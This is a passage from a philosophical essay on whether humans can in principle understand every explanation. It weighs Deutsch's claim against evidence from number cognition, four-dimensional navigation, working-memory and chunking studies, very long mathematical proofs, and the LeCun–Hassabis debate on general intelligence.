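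Suppose the shortest program that produces an environment's output is 1,000 bits long on average, and an AI predicts that output, leaving only 300 bits uncertain. Someone with a completely faithful explanation of the AI could use it to compute the AI's predictions, and would then need about 300 more bits to specify the output. If the explanation were much shorter than 700 bits, combining it with those 300 bits would give a program shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible. An AI that predicts the same environment better therefore needs a longer explanation.

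Suzuki and Wang use shortness as a stand-in for interpretability, because people can read and remember only so much. This is reasonable for an impossibility proof, since we can't interpret an explanation that is too long for us to take in. But the theorem distinguishes human readers from other minds only by how much they can take in, and Deutsch assumes we can use as much paper as we like. The theorem also covers only explanations of the AI's entire behaviour. Explanatory Optimism is the view that we can understand what is *important*, so it could still be true despite the theorem, though someone would have to say what counts as important.

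*Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (2026) presents a formal logical language for statements about how well different agents understand something, with numbered levels of understanding. In earlier systems, the same explanations supported the same statements for every agent. Here they can vary between agents, as a theory of explanatory classes would need. But the system takes some understanding for granted, such as at least a minimal understanding of certain self-evident truths, like the fact that "*p* and *q*" implies "*p*". We can use it to state that one mind understands more than another, but not to work out what either could ever come to understand.

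### What a proof would have to supply

The proof that U is universal has two parts: a way to write any machine's table as a string of 0s and 1s, and one fixed table that can read any such string and carry out the instructions it encodes. The first part may carry over to explanations, at least if every mind that can state an explanation can write it down. For the second part to carry over, someone would have to show that humans can use any explanation written this way to understand what it explains.

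For this she would need a definition of understanding that excludes the Ackermann clerk and the man in the Chinese room. Testing their answers wouldn't be enough, because both give the right ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi face a similar problem with networks, and they require a faithful explanation to match the network's internal steps as well as its outputs. But two people can understand the same theorem in different ways, one by picturing it and the other through algebra, so a definition that required the same steps would exclude too much.

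Defining the explanations would not be enough either. Logicians have defined formal proof exactly, but their definition doesn't guarantee that someone who checks every line of a proof will see why the theorem is true.

To cover discovery as well, the proof would have to show that our way of making and criticising conjectures never gets permanently stuck. Showing this would require an account of how people think of new ideas, and Deutsch agrees that nobody has one.

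A critic could prove him wrong with much less. Knowing only that the automaton has a fixed number of states was enough to identify a task it must fail at. A human brain also has a limited number of states, but a notebook makes up for that in computation. So the critic would have to find some other fact about the human mind and show that it rules out understanding a particular kind of explanation, however many notebooks we fill.

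## What experiments show about new concepts and working memory

If Fodor is right about learning, people can never acquire a primitive concept that wasn't innate, so they can't understand an explanation that needs one. Working memory might also limit people, because some explanations may make sense only to someone who can hold many parts in mind at once, and taking notes doesn't increase how many parts a person can hold. Psychologists have evidence on both possibilities, mostly from young children and small groups of adults.

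### How children learn to count

The psychologist Susan Carey argues that children acquire at least one concept that isn't innate, the concept of a whole number. Babies can keep track of up to about three objects individually, and they can tell that sixteen dots are more than eight. Neither ability is enough for a child to think of exactly seven, because the first stops at about three objects and the second is too imprecise to tell seven from eight.

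*Absence perception and the philosophy of zero* outlines Carey's account of what happens next. A child first learns the number words as a meaningless list, like "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". She then works out that "one" goes with a single thing and all the other words with more than one. If an experimenter asks an English-speaking child of about 30 months for one fish, she hands over one. If he asks for two or five, she hands over several, whichever number he said. Psychologists call her a "one-knower", and according to *Differential Development of Children’s Understanding of the Cardinality of Small Numbers*, she becomes a "two-knower" some months later. She learns the meanings of the words up to about "four" by connecting them with collections small enough to take in at a glance.

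Meanwhile she may be able to recite much more of the list. *Transparent number-naming system gives only limited advantage for preschooler's numerical development* describes research by Karen Wynn in which many three-year-olds who could count to five couldn't hand over five objects. In Carey's account, the final step is an induction. The child notices that each step from "one" to "four" means one more object, and concludes that the same is true of every later word. She can now think of exactly seven for the first time.

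Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield objected in 2006 that this step presupposes what it is supposed to explain. The meanings of the first few number words fit many number systems besides ours. For example, the words might repeat after every ten, so that "one" applied to both one fish and eleven fish. A child who had dealt only with small collections would have no evidence against this. To prefer our system, she would already have to assume that the numbers never loop back, which is a large part of what she was supposed to be learning.

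Carey's defenders can answer that every generalisation from a few cases has this problem. A child who burns her hand on a stove could conclude that stoves are hot only on that day of the week. She doesn't, and nobody infers that she knew about stoves beforehand. This reasonably explains how a child picks the right hypothesis, but Fodor asked how she could form that hypothesis. To think "each word means one more than the last", she needs an idea of *one more* that applies to collections of any size. If she already has that idea, she may only be learning names for things she could already think about.

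We can express any particular whole number without number words. "Exactly two" means that there is a thing, and a different thing, and nothing else. Expressing "exactly seven" this way takes a longer sentence, with seven things, a statement that the two things in each of the 21 pairs are different, and a statement that there is nothing else. Someone with the concepts *thing*, *different* and *nothing else* therefore has the concepts needed to construct *exactly seven*, although nobody could keep that sentence in mind while counting fish. So learning to count lets children think things that they couldn't in practice think before. It is harder to say whether those thoughts were outside their conceptual repertoire.

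There is also some doubt about when the induction happens. Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner reported in 2012 that many children who could count out a requested number of objects still didn't know that adding one object takes you to the next number word. These children seem to have learnt counting as a procedure, as the clerk learnt the Ackermann rules, before understanding it.

Overall, the research on counting favours those who think the repertoire can grow. But it would refute Fodor only if someone could describe the last step without already using the concept of number, and even then it would concern a single concept. The research also gives the middle view some support, because in Carey's account the child depends on a list of words that other people invented.

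### Number without number words

If the list of words matters so much, people whose language has no number words should have trouble with exact quantities. The Pirahã, hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon, speak such a language. In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) showed six speakers a spool of thread, then added spools one at a time until there were ten, asking each time how many there were. With four speakers, they started at ten and took spools away. Earlier researchers had translated the word *hói* as "one". As the number of spools rose, speakers used it only for a single spool, but as the number fell, they used it for as many as six. It seems to mean something like "few", so Pirahã has no word for any exact number, not even one.

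Frank and colleagues then asked 14 adults, most of those in one village, to put out as many balloons as there were spools. The task had five versions, and only nine of the participants did the last one.

| What the experimenter did with the spools | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Laid them in an evenly spaced line | 54 of 56 |
| Laid them in a line, in irregular clumps | 50 of 56 |
| Laid them in a line pointing away from the participant | 24 of 56 |
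| Laid them in a line, then hid them behind a folder | 24 of 56 |
| Dropped them one by one into a cup | 12 of 36 |

The participants did well when they could put a balloon next to each spool, but badly when they had to keep track of the quantity across space or time. In the harder tasks, they made larger mistakes with larger numbers, as people do when they estimate. Frank and colleagues concluded that people can have the idea of an exact quantity without words for it, and that number words are a "cognitive technology" for remembering and comparing exact quantities. They noted that their result doesn't show the Pirahã can think of exactly seven, because someone can put one balloon beside each spool without thinking about the total.

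Number words don't seem to permanently change how people see quantities, either. In *Language as a Cognitive Technology* (2008), Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson report that English speakers match quantities much as the Pirahã do when experimenters keep them from counting.

These studies fit Vlerick and Boudry's view well, because number words, like other scaffolding, help only while a person is using them. The studies may also offer Fodor some support, since part of the concept of exact number seems to have existed without the words.

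But some researchers doubt the near-perfect scores. Cognition and Culture's *The debate over maths in the Amazon* reports that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene did not believe the result and that the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke suspected experimental bias. Peter Gordon's earlier study had found mistakes even in the easiest task. Frank and colleagues think this may be because Gordon used batteries, which could roll on an uneven surface. When Caleb Everett and Keren Madora repeated the easiest task a few years later, the people they tested couldn't reliably match more than three objects. They suggested the villagers in the 2008 study had done better because Madora had previously taught invented number words in their village. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, which compares three studies of the Pirahã, concludes that language helps people recognise exact quantities above three.

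If Madora's lessons did make the difference, the results support Deutsch more than they first appear to, because adults would have learnt to do something that others in their culture couldn't. But Daniel Everett, one of the researchers in the 2008 study, had taught evening classes in counting to Pirahã adults for eight months, and reported that none of them learnt to count to ten. Neither the lessons nor the classes were controlled experiments. The matching tasks measured what people could do on one day, so they are weak evidence of what the same people could have learnt.

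### A maze in four dimensions

Experiments on four-dimensional space come closer to measuring learning. Nobody has lived in such a space, and evolution can't have prepared anyone for it. In *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans*, Aflalo and Graziano (2008) had five adults play a computer game at home, typically for 15 minutes to an hour a day over several weeks. The player travels to the end of a corridor with three bends, then has to turn to face her starting point, which she can no longer see.

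In the hardest version, each of the four stretches of corridor runs along a different dimension. Aflalo and Graziano called the two directions of the fourth dimension "hot" and "cold", and the program coloured things redder or bluer the further they lay in those directions. But the player can't keep track of the fourth dimension separately, as if it were a temperature, because directions change places whenever she turns a corner. A stretch of corridor that ran towards hot may now run to her right.

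Random pointing would put her 90° off on average. She could do much better by using three dimensions perfectly and ignoring the fourth. If all four stretches were 1 unit long, the three she used would take her √3 units in a straight line, so she would be off by the angle whose tangent is 1/√3, which is 30°. In the actual mazes the stretches varied in length, and a simulated player who used this strategy was 28° off on average. So a human player has to average less than 28° off to show that she is using all four dimensions.

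Four of the five did, with average errors between 7.6° and 16.8° over their last ten mazes. The best of them needed only 52 mazes and 98 minutes. Another was stuck at about 46° for more than a hundred mazes, then improved quickly and finished at 15.7°, about as good as the same player's result in three dimensions. The fifth finished at 28.1°, no better than the simulation. This player stopped after about 160 mazes, so we don't know whether more practice would have helped.

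Aflalo and Graziano suggest that the brain has general rules for handling distances and rotations, rather than a fixed map of three-dimensional space, and can apply these rules to other spaces with practice. This is evidence against the kind of inference Boudry's alien anthropologists made.

However, someone can solve the maze without picturing anything. *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* (Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh, 2020), a review of this research, reports an objection by the psychologist Ranxiao Frances Wang that players could use algebra. For example, a player could keep a running total of how far she has gone in each dimension and swap the totals whenever she turns a corner. She would then have representational but not imaginative access to the fourth dimension.

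In 2009, Michael Ambinder, Wang and others tried to measure something closer to imagination. In virtual reality, they showed four adults a series of three-dimensional slices through a four-dimensional relative of the tetrahedron, much as a doctor looks at slices of a body in a scan. The participants judged lengths and angles without feedback. The true values accounted for between 29 and 81 per cent of the variation in their answers, depending on the person and the task. Ambinder and colleagues thought the participants were using primitive, short-lived mental images.

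Wang later pointed out that a length has only one dimension and an angle only two, even in a four-dimensional space. She therefore asked three adults to estimate four-dimensional volumes, and again their estimates rose with the true values. Other researchers have debated whether even this task requires a four-dimensional representation. In a larger experiment, twelve people had up to three hours to explore a four-dimensional cube before trying to navigate around it. Eight succeeded, three did poorly and one dropped out.

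People may learn to act in a strange space without it looking any less strange to them. Ogmen and colleagues mention people who learned to ride a bicycle through city streets while wearing glasses that turned everything upside down. In general, the world never came to look upright to these people.

The four-dimensional experiments favour Deutsch and the middle view over the view that evolution fixed our spatial concepts. They don't bear on Fodor's argument, because a fourth dimension is just one more direction at right angles to the others, and the participants already had the concepts *direction*, *right angle* and *one more*. A new primitive concept would be more like colour for someone who had only ever heard sounds, and to teach one, an experimenter would first have to find one that the participants lacked. The samples are also very small. If four people can learn something, that refutes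 the claim that nobody can, but it doesn't show how widespread the ability is.

### How much a person can hold at once

Harald Striepe's doubt about Greg Egan's notebook rests on the limits of working memory. In 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed many experiments and estimated that adults can hold about four items in working memory at once when they can't rehearse or group them.

*Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (2024) describes a dispute over Cowan's estimate of four. Juan Pascual-Leone replied that Cowan had counted pieces of information but not the mental procedures people must keep active while using them, and thought that counting both would give a number closer to seven. Cowan answered that the tasks that produce a result of seven give people time to rehearse and group the items. Psychologists also disagree about what causes the limit. *Limitless capacity* lists theories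 that memory has a fixed number of slots, that it is a resource people spread over everything they remember, and that some information lasts only a limited time. The difference between four and seven hardly matters to Deutsch's argument, since a theory with a hundred connected parts would exceed either limit.

Remembering a list is much easier than understanding how its items affect one another. In *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge*, Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007) propose that memory and reasoning have related limits, and that reasoning is limited by how many relationships between elements a person can keep active.

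Graeme Halford and three colleagues tested this limit in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They asked 30 academics and graduate students who were used to interpreting data to complete sentences describing graphs, some of which were about cakes. Suppose people give fresh chocolate cake a score of 7 and frozen chocolate cake 5, but give fresh carrot cake 8 and frozen carrot cake 3. They prefer fresh cake by 2 points if it is chocolate and by 5 points if it is carrot, so the flavour changes the preference by 3 points. This is a two-way interaction. If the cakes can also be iced or plain, and icing changes that 3-point difference, there is a three-way interaction. Each further variable can change the interaction among the others in the same way, and it doubles the number of bars in the graph, from 4 for two variables to 32 for five.

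The participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and with five-way interactions they did no better than chance. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press report on the study, quotes participants' remarks after the hardest problems, such as "I kept losing information." Halford's team concluded that four variables are about the most people can handle at once.

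According to a University of Queensland statement (2005), an overloaded worker may fall back on a simpler version of her task that leaves something out, and so make the wrong decision. Similarly, a scientist might understand only a simplified version of a theory but think she understood the theory itself, and she wouldn't feel confused enough to notice the mistake.

This is the best experimental evidence that Striepe and Rees have. The participants were experts at this sort of problem, and they failed when one or two variables were added. But Halford's team chose the task because it is hard to break into smaller ones, and scientists break problems into smaller ones whenever they can. Anyone with a pencil can work out a five-way interaction by subtracting the 32 bars in pairs to get 16 differences, subtracting those in pairs to get 8, and continuing until one number is left. This takes 31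 subtractions and never requires thinking about more than two numbers at once.

It is unclear whether she then understands the interaction. She knows how large it is and where it came from, and she can work out that if any one bar were a point higher, the answer would rise or fall by one point. In this respect she is like the girl who multiplied 47 by 36, not the man in the Chinese room. But she might still be unable to say what the number means in terms of cakes. The experiment shows that people can't take in such a relationship all at once, but it leaves open whether they can understand it piece by piece and whether any important theory contains a relationship of this kind.

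### Packing many items into one

People also get around the limit by chunking, or grouping several items into one unit. A baker who reads "cream the butter, sugar and egg together" remembers one step instead of three ingredients.

In 1980, K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported that a student with an ordinary memory had learned to repeat 79 random digits in order, up from about seven. He practised for about 230 hours over about a year and a half, while an experimenter read out the digits at one per second. The student was a keen runner, so he remembered many groups of digits as running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He then combined these groups into larger ones. But when the experimenter switched to letters, the student could repeat only about six.

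His working memory apparently hadn't grown, since practice with digits didn't help him with letters. He had learned to put more into each unit. If a person can hold four units, and each can contain four smaller ones, then two levels of packing hold 16 items, three levels hold 64, and ten levels hold more than a million. The result is strong evidence for the middle view, and Deutsch needs a mechanism like this to explain how a fixed brain could understand larger and larger theories.

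But a string of random digits is unusually easy to pack, because no digit depends on any other. The student could store 3492 as a running time and ignore it until he needed to recite it. A theory is harder to pack when its parts affect one another. Halford illustrated this with speed, which is distance divided by time. A physics student can treat speed as one quantity and use it to define acceleration, then use acceleration to define force. But while she treats speed as one quantity, she can't consider how it changes with distance and time. To do that she has to unpack it, and then she has more items to hold in mind again.

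So chunking works when the parts inside a unit barely affect the parts of other units, or affect them only through the unit as a whole. To calculate the force on a ball, the student needs its acceleration but not the distances and times used to work it out. If every part of a theory depended directly on the details of every other part, chunking wouldn't help her much.

### Can every explanation come apart?

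Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organisations make decisions, argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that most complex systems in nature consist of parts that interact weakly with one another but strongly within themselves. Examples include the cells of a body and the atoms in a molecule. A biologist can study how a heart pumps without following every molecule in it. Simon suggested that if there are important complex systems without this structure, we may largely fail to observe or understand them. He thereby described a possible limit of the kind Deutsch asks for, identifying both a feature of our minds and the sort of thing it might prevent us from understanding. But Simon didn't identify any such system, and the limit would also apply to larger minds with finite working memory, whose only advantage might be that they could handle bigger parts.

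Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that people break problems into parts because each person has only one brain with a fixed amount of computing power, and that a system with enough power wouldn't need to. His example is Rubik's cube. Researchers using computers have found that every position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions have little structure and amount to a gigantic table of what to do in each position. The fastest human players need about 50 moves, but they follow steps, such as finishing one side first, that can be explained in a short booklet. Griffiths also mentions Go experts who found a computer's play "alien" because they couldn't tell what goals its moves served. Chess grandmasters, however, have since learned some new concepts from a chess program.

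The shortest solution to the cube may not be a counterexample to Deutsch's claim, even though people can use it without seeming to understand it. By his standard, a table of moves isn't an explanation, so there may be nothing to understand beyond the fact that these moves are the shortest. Deutsch might say the same of anything that can't be broken into parts, but he would have to derive this from what an explanation is. If he simply refused to count anything too complex for people to understand as an explanation, his claim would be true by definition, and we would learn nothing from it about human minds.

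Mathematics has a case where we know the whole is too large for most people to master. A group in mathematics is a collection of operations, such as the rotations that leave a square looking the same. Doing one operation after another gives a result that is also in the collection, and each operation has an opposite that undoes it. The square's four rotations break down into smaller groups, roughly as 4 breaks down into 2 × 2, but the five rotations of a regular pentagon don't. Mathematicians call a group that doesn't break down this way "simple", and simple groups are to finite groups roughly what prime numbers are to whole numbers.

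The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that says every such group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the largest of which has about 8 × 10<sup>53</sup> elements. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof over half a century, and it runs to roughly 10,000 pages in several hundred articles. Daniel Gorenstein, who organised much of the work, announced in 1983 that it was complete. But the part on one class of groups was only an unfinished manuscript, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith did not fill the gap until 2004, with about 1,200 more pages.

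Different people understood different parts of this proof, and quite possibly nobody has checked all of it. But people could connect its parts, unlike the thousand steps of the brain disease. Walter Feit and John Thompson proved one of its early results in 1963, in 255 pages. It implies that the only simple groups with an odd number of elements are those that work like the rotations of a regular polygon with a prime number of sides. Someone who needs this result can use that one sentence without reading the 255 pages, so the theorem works as a chunk. The leading specialists also understood the strategy of the whole proof and could study the details of any part that worried them.

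The classification therefore supports the idea that people can divide an enormous argument into pieces small enough for one person to understand, and that some people can also see how the pieces fit together. It would be stronger evidence if mathematicians had chosen the theorem at random, but they can only publish proofs they have found, and they can only find proofs whose steps are small enough for them to take. If every proof of some truth required a step too large for any human mind, we wouldn't expect to find a proof of it in the journals.

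The gap that lasted until 2004 also shows that when specialists divide up the work, they can rely on one another's results without noticing at once that one is missing. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began to write a shorter and more unified proof, partly because so few people knew how the original fitted together, and others have since joined them. A reader might follow a fully correct proof and still wonder why there are 26 exceptions and not 25 or 30. The proof establishes the number by eliminating every other possibility case by case, which doesn't make it seem any less arbitrary. Mathematicians may one day find a short reason for it, or there may be no reason beyond the cases themselves.

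## What "in principle" means when time, memory and life are finite

In December 2025, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun, who was leaving Meta, said on a podcast that our generality is "simply an illusion", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that brains are approximate Turing machines, which are in theory "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)".

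LeCun answered that a person with an endless supply of pens and paper can carry out any computation, but is hopelessly inefficient at most of them. Someone who did one step of a calculation each second, eight hours a day for 60 years, would complete about 630 million steps, fewer than an ordinary laptop does in a second.

Hassabis and LeCun therefore agree on the main facts. They disagree about whether to judge a mind by what it could do with unlimited resources or by what it can do with the resources it has. Deutsch's claim that people can *in principle* understand anything explicable raises the same question. A mathematician would need years to read the 10,000-page proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but no one would say that this puts it beyond human understanding. It is less clear whether a proof that would take her ten thousand years to read is also within human understanding.

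LeCun says, for example, that people are bad at chess because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, adds that even Magnus Carlsen, considered by many the greatest player ever, isn't good at chess by the standard of computers. Hassabis found it more remarkable that people with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all. Neither point settles much about understanding. A grandmaster can often follow a computer's winning line and see why it wins, even if he would never have found it.

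### Counting what a mind could compute

LeCun also has a mathematical argument, and he gave the first half of it in an earlier interview with Lex Fridman (*Yann LeCun*, AI Podcast). About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose each fibre is either active or inactive, so the eye sends a string of a million bits. To recognise a pattern, the brain needs a rule that gives a yes or a no for every possible string. The cards in the "zib" example had four features, so there were 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16, kinds of card and 2<sup>16</sup> possible rules. With a million features there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible strings and 2<sup>(2<sup>1,000,000</sup>)</sup> possible rules. Written out, the exponent 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> is 301,030 digits long.

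The second half is about the brain, which has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If 32 bits are enough to describe each synapse, 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits describe them all, so a brain can be set up in at most 2<sup>(3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup>)</sup> ways. Unaided human brains can compute at most that many rules between them. Here the exponent has only 16 digits. Almost every possible rule is one that no unaided brain will ever compute.

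This is correct, but it is just as true of any other finite mind. A mind that stored one bit in each of the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe could compute at most 2<sup>(10<sup>80</sup>)</sup> rules, which is also almost none of them. Deutsch's opponents need something that another mind could understand and we couldn't, and the count doesn't provide one.

Most of these rules also have no explanation. The only sure way to specify a rule is a full table that lists the answer for every string. Some rules have much shorter descriptions, such as "say yes if more than half of the bits are 1". Most rules don't, because there are too few short descriptions. If the table is *N* bits long, there are 2<sup>*N*</sup> possible tables, but fewer than 2<sup>*N* − 10</sup> descriptions that are more than ten bits shorter. So fewer than one rule in a thousand has a description that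 saves more than ten bits.

A table like this is easy to vary in Deutsch's sense, since anyone could change one answer without affecting the rest. Someone might be able to explain where the table came from, perhaps by saying that its author tossed a coin for each entry. But the answers themselves have no pattern for any mind to explain. These rules can't be explained, so they don't affect what a universal explainer must understand.

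LeCun's example of a gas is more relevant. Physicists describe a gas with a few numbers, such as its pressure and temperature, and leave out the position and momentum of each molecule. LeCun says "heat" is our name for what we don't know about the molecules. He told Fridman that there might be some very strong structure in how they move, which we are "just not wired to perceive". If there is, it has an explanation that another mind might know.

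But we can often find out about things that we aren't wired to perceive. LeCun asked Fridman to imagine a device in the optic nerve that permanently shuffles its million fibres. He argued that even a baby with this device would never learn to see properly, because signals from neighbouring points would arrive at distant places in the visual cortex, where neurons connect only with their neighbours. He may well be right. But a scientist who recorded the signals could work out how the device had shuffled them, because neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so their fibres would tend to be active together. A full list of where each fibre goes would take about 20 bits per fibre, or 2.5 megabytes in total. The scientist could then build a second device that put the fibres back in order. The visual cortex is specialised, as LeCun says, but that doesn't stop people from understanding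 how the device shuffled its input.

Goldfeder and colleagues write that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. But people discovered the blind spot in each eye even though they can't perceive it either. Anyone can find it by closing one eye and moving a card with two dots on it until one of the dots disappears.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a mind with finite energy would have almost none for any one task if it spread that energy over infinitely many. But a universal machine like U doesn't need to prepare for every task, because it can read the instructions for whichever one comes up.

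Some explanations are short enough for a person to take in, and some descriptions may be too long for any mind that could physically exist. This leaves the two sides to disagree only about the cases in between, where there may be true explanations that are far too long for us but short enough for a larger mind.

### Five readings of "can understand in principle"

Whether people could understand such an explanation depends on what resources we assume they have. The claim that humans can understand something in principle can be read in at least five ways.

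| Who would do the understanding | Who has this reading in mind |
|---|---|
| A human with unlimited time, paper and computers | Deutsch and Egan, and Hassabis when he speaks of learning. Chomsky, Fodor and McGinn suspect that there would still be gaps |
| An enhanced successor, with a larger or altered brain | Deutsch, when he discusses a missing piece of brain. McGinn allows it for the experiences of bats |
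| A civilisation, over many generations | Vlerick, Boudry and Edis, and Dennett |
| One person with tools, in one lifetime | Rees, when he worries about brains that have computers to help them. LeCun thinks people would manage only a sliver of possible problems |
| One person without tools, in one lifetime | Rees, when he writes of "unaided" brains. No one in the dispute thinks such a person could understand everything |

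The readings mostly become more modest from top to bottom, but the order of the first two isn't strict. A person with endless paper still has the working memory she was born with. If some explanation makes sense only to a mind that can hold forty things at once, an enhanced successor might understand it even though she couldn't, no matter how long she spent taking notes.

Many of the disagreements are partly about which reading to use. Hassabis makes a claim about the first reading and LeCun replies with a fact about the fourth, so both can be right. When Deutsch tells Rees that nothing that can be explained is beyond us, he means the first reading, but Rees was wondering what people will actually manage to understand with whatever computers they have.

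Chomsky disagrees with Deutsch on the first reading too. The rat in his example would not work out the prime-number maze even if it lived for a million years, because the limit is on the concepts its mind can form. Rees and LeCun are mostly concerned with limits that more time or memory would remove.

The third reading is too weak for Deutsch's claim, which is about what each of us could understand. Griffiths points out that people can't copy the contents of one brain into another, so they rely on teaching, writing and institutions to carry knowledge past the end of a life. This works well, but every new generation has to learn the old results before it can add to them. If a field now takes five years to learn and each generation adds another two, then after 30 generations it will take 65 years, and nobody will finish learning it in time to discover anything. But teachers also find faster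 ways to teach old results. A physics student learns most of Newton's mechanics in a few months, because later physicists rewrote it in better notation. So whether one person can still learn what a civilisation knows depends on whether people can shorten old explanations about as fast as they find new ones. They have often managed to, but some explanations may be impossible to make short.

A theory that takes ten thousand years to read isn't cognitively closed to us by Vlerick and Boudry's standard, because a person with an ordinary brain and a very long life could read it. But it would be odd to tell someone who will die in forty years that she can understand it.

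### A lifetime's reading

A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through 120,000 words a day. If she does this every day for 60 years, she will read about 2.6 billion words. If each word takes up six characters, including the space after it, all that text fits into about 16 gigabytes.

This estimate is very generous, because people don't read difficult things at 250 words a minute. At that speed, the classification of finite simple groups would take a month or two to read. At a page a day, which is more realistic for a hard proof, it would take 27 years, so one person could just about read it all in a career.

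Some proofs are far longer than this. Three whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3<sup>2</sup> + 4<sup>2</sup> = 5<sup>2</sup>, form a Pythagorean triple. In the 1980s or earlier, the mathematician Ronald Graham offered a small prize for determining whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that this is impossible. The computation took about two days on 800 cores, and the proof takes up almost 200 terabytes.

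Researchers first turned the question into a formula in logic, with a variable for each number representing whether it is red. For every triple, one part of the formula rules out all three numbers being red and another rules out all three being blue. The program then split the problem into about a million cases by fixing the colours of some of the numbers, and showed that every case leads to a contradiction. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) explains that the numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured without a single-coloured triple, but not the numbers up to 7,825. Anyone can confirm the result for 7,824 by checking a single list of colours. The 200 terabytes are needed to show that no list works for 7,825.

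Our reader would need more than 12,000 lifetimes to read this proof. Even the 68-gigabyte compressed version, from which a computer can rebuild the rest, would take her more than four. Yet a computer can check the proof with very little memory, like the clerk who computes the Ackermann function one line at a time. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check of the result, in which researchers generated the million cases again. The detailed version of their proof took up 389 terabytes, but the checking program never used more than 67 megabytes of memory.

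So mathematicians know that the theorem is true, and they understand the formula, the method and the reasons to trust the checker. They don't know why the limit is 7,825. It is not clear that a mind able to take in the whole 200-terabyte proof would understand more than we do, so this may not be the kind of case Deutsch's opponents need. Such a mind would have seen a million cases fail and might still wonder why they all did. As with the 26 exceptional simple groups, there may be a short reason that nobody has found, which we could understand too. If there is none, a larger mind could read more of the proof than we can, but there would be no further explanation for it to understand.

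A better case would be an equally long explanation whose parts all depend on one another, so that nobody could shorten it without losing the point. The brain may be the place to look for one, since Rees guesses that we will reach the limits of our understanding there before we reach them in physics. By LeCun's figures, writing down the synapses of one brain would take 400 terabytes, about twice the size of the proof. Deutsch can reply that we don't need a record of every synapse to understand how brains think, just as we don't need the position of every molecule to understand why a gas gets hotter when we compress it. This is a good reply if thought has laws as simple as those of gases, but nobody knows whether it does.

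### When is it fair to ignore a limit?

Scientists often ignore limits for good reasons. Chomsky did so in the 1960s when he distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of her language, from performance, her use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Most people get lost in the sentence "The key the guard the prisoner bribed dropped was rusty." But it follows the ordinary rules of English, and anyone with a pencil can work out that the prisoner bribed the guard, the guard dropped the key, and the key was rusty. The rules don't limit how many times a speaker may put one clause inside another. So Chomsky attributed the difficulty to memory and left it out of his account of what speakers know.

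Deutsch could apply Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance to understanding. Our competence would be universal, and short lives and small memories would limit only our performance. But Chomsky could point to a set of grammatical rules and show that people follow them further when they have more time or a pencil. Deutsch has no such rules for explanation. The distinction also doesn't rule out limits on competence itself, since a human with a perfect memory might still lack some concept.

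Strict finitists go to the other extreme. They think mathematics should deal only with what people could actually do, so it has no place for a number too large for anyone to write down. Michael Dummett, an English philosopher, argued in 1975 that this view is incoherent. Suppose people write numbers as rows of strokes. Someone can write one stroke, and if she can write a row of a certain length, she can surely add one more. It follows that she can write a row of any length. But she can't, because at one stroke a second she would die before she reached ten billion. Dummett concluded that "a number someone can write in practice" doesn't pick out a definite collection of numbers. Crispin Wright, a British philosopher, replied in 1982 that Dummett hadn't refuted strict finitism, because words like "tall" lead to the same sort of paradox and we still use them.

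The paradox creates a problem for both sides. A critic of Deutsch can't name the exact length at which an explanation becomes too long for a human, but some lengths can still be clearly too long. It is also risky to argue that people face no limit because they can always take one more step. Another step may always be possible for someone, but it doesn't follow that any one person can take them all. The swamp that Boudry and colleagues describe has this weakness.

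What people can do in practice also depends on their notation. The Ackermann function value A(4, 2) is far too large to write in tally strokes. In ordinary decimal notation it has 19,729 digits, which someone could copy out in an afternoon. Written as 2<sup>65536</sup> − 3, it takes only a few characters. A better notation can therefore remove a limit that looks fixed, as long as the thing being written has a short description.

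### Costs that grow too fast

In 2008, Scott Aaronson argued that we could follow a faster mind in slow motion, but he later made a strong case against treating time as a merely practical limit. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) compares reading a 400-page book with reading every possible 400-page book. He thinks this difference in quantity is so vast that we have to treat it as a difference in kind.

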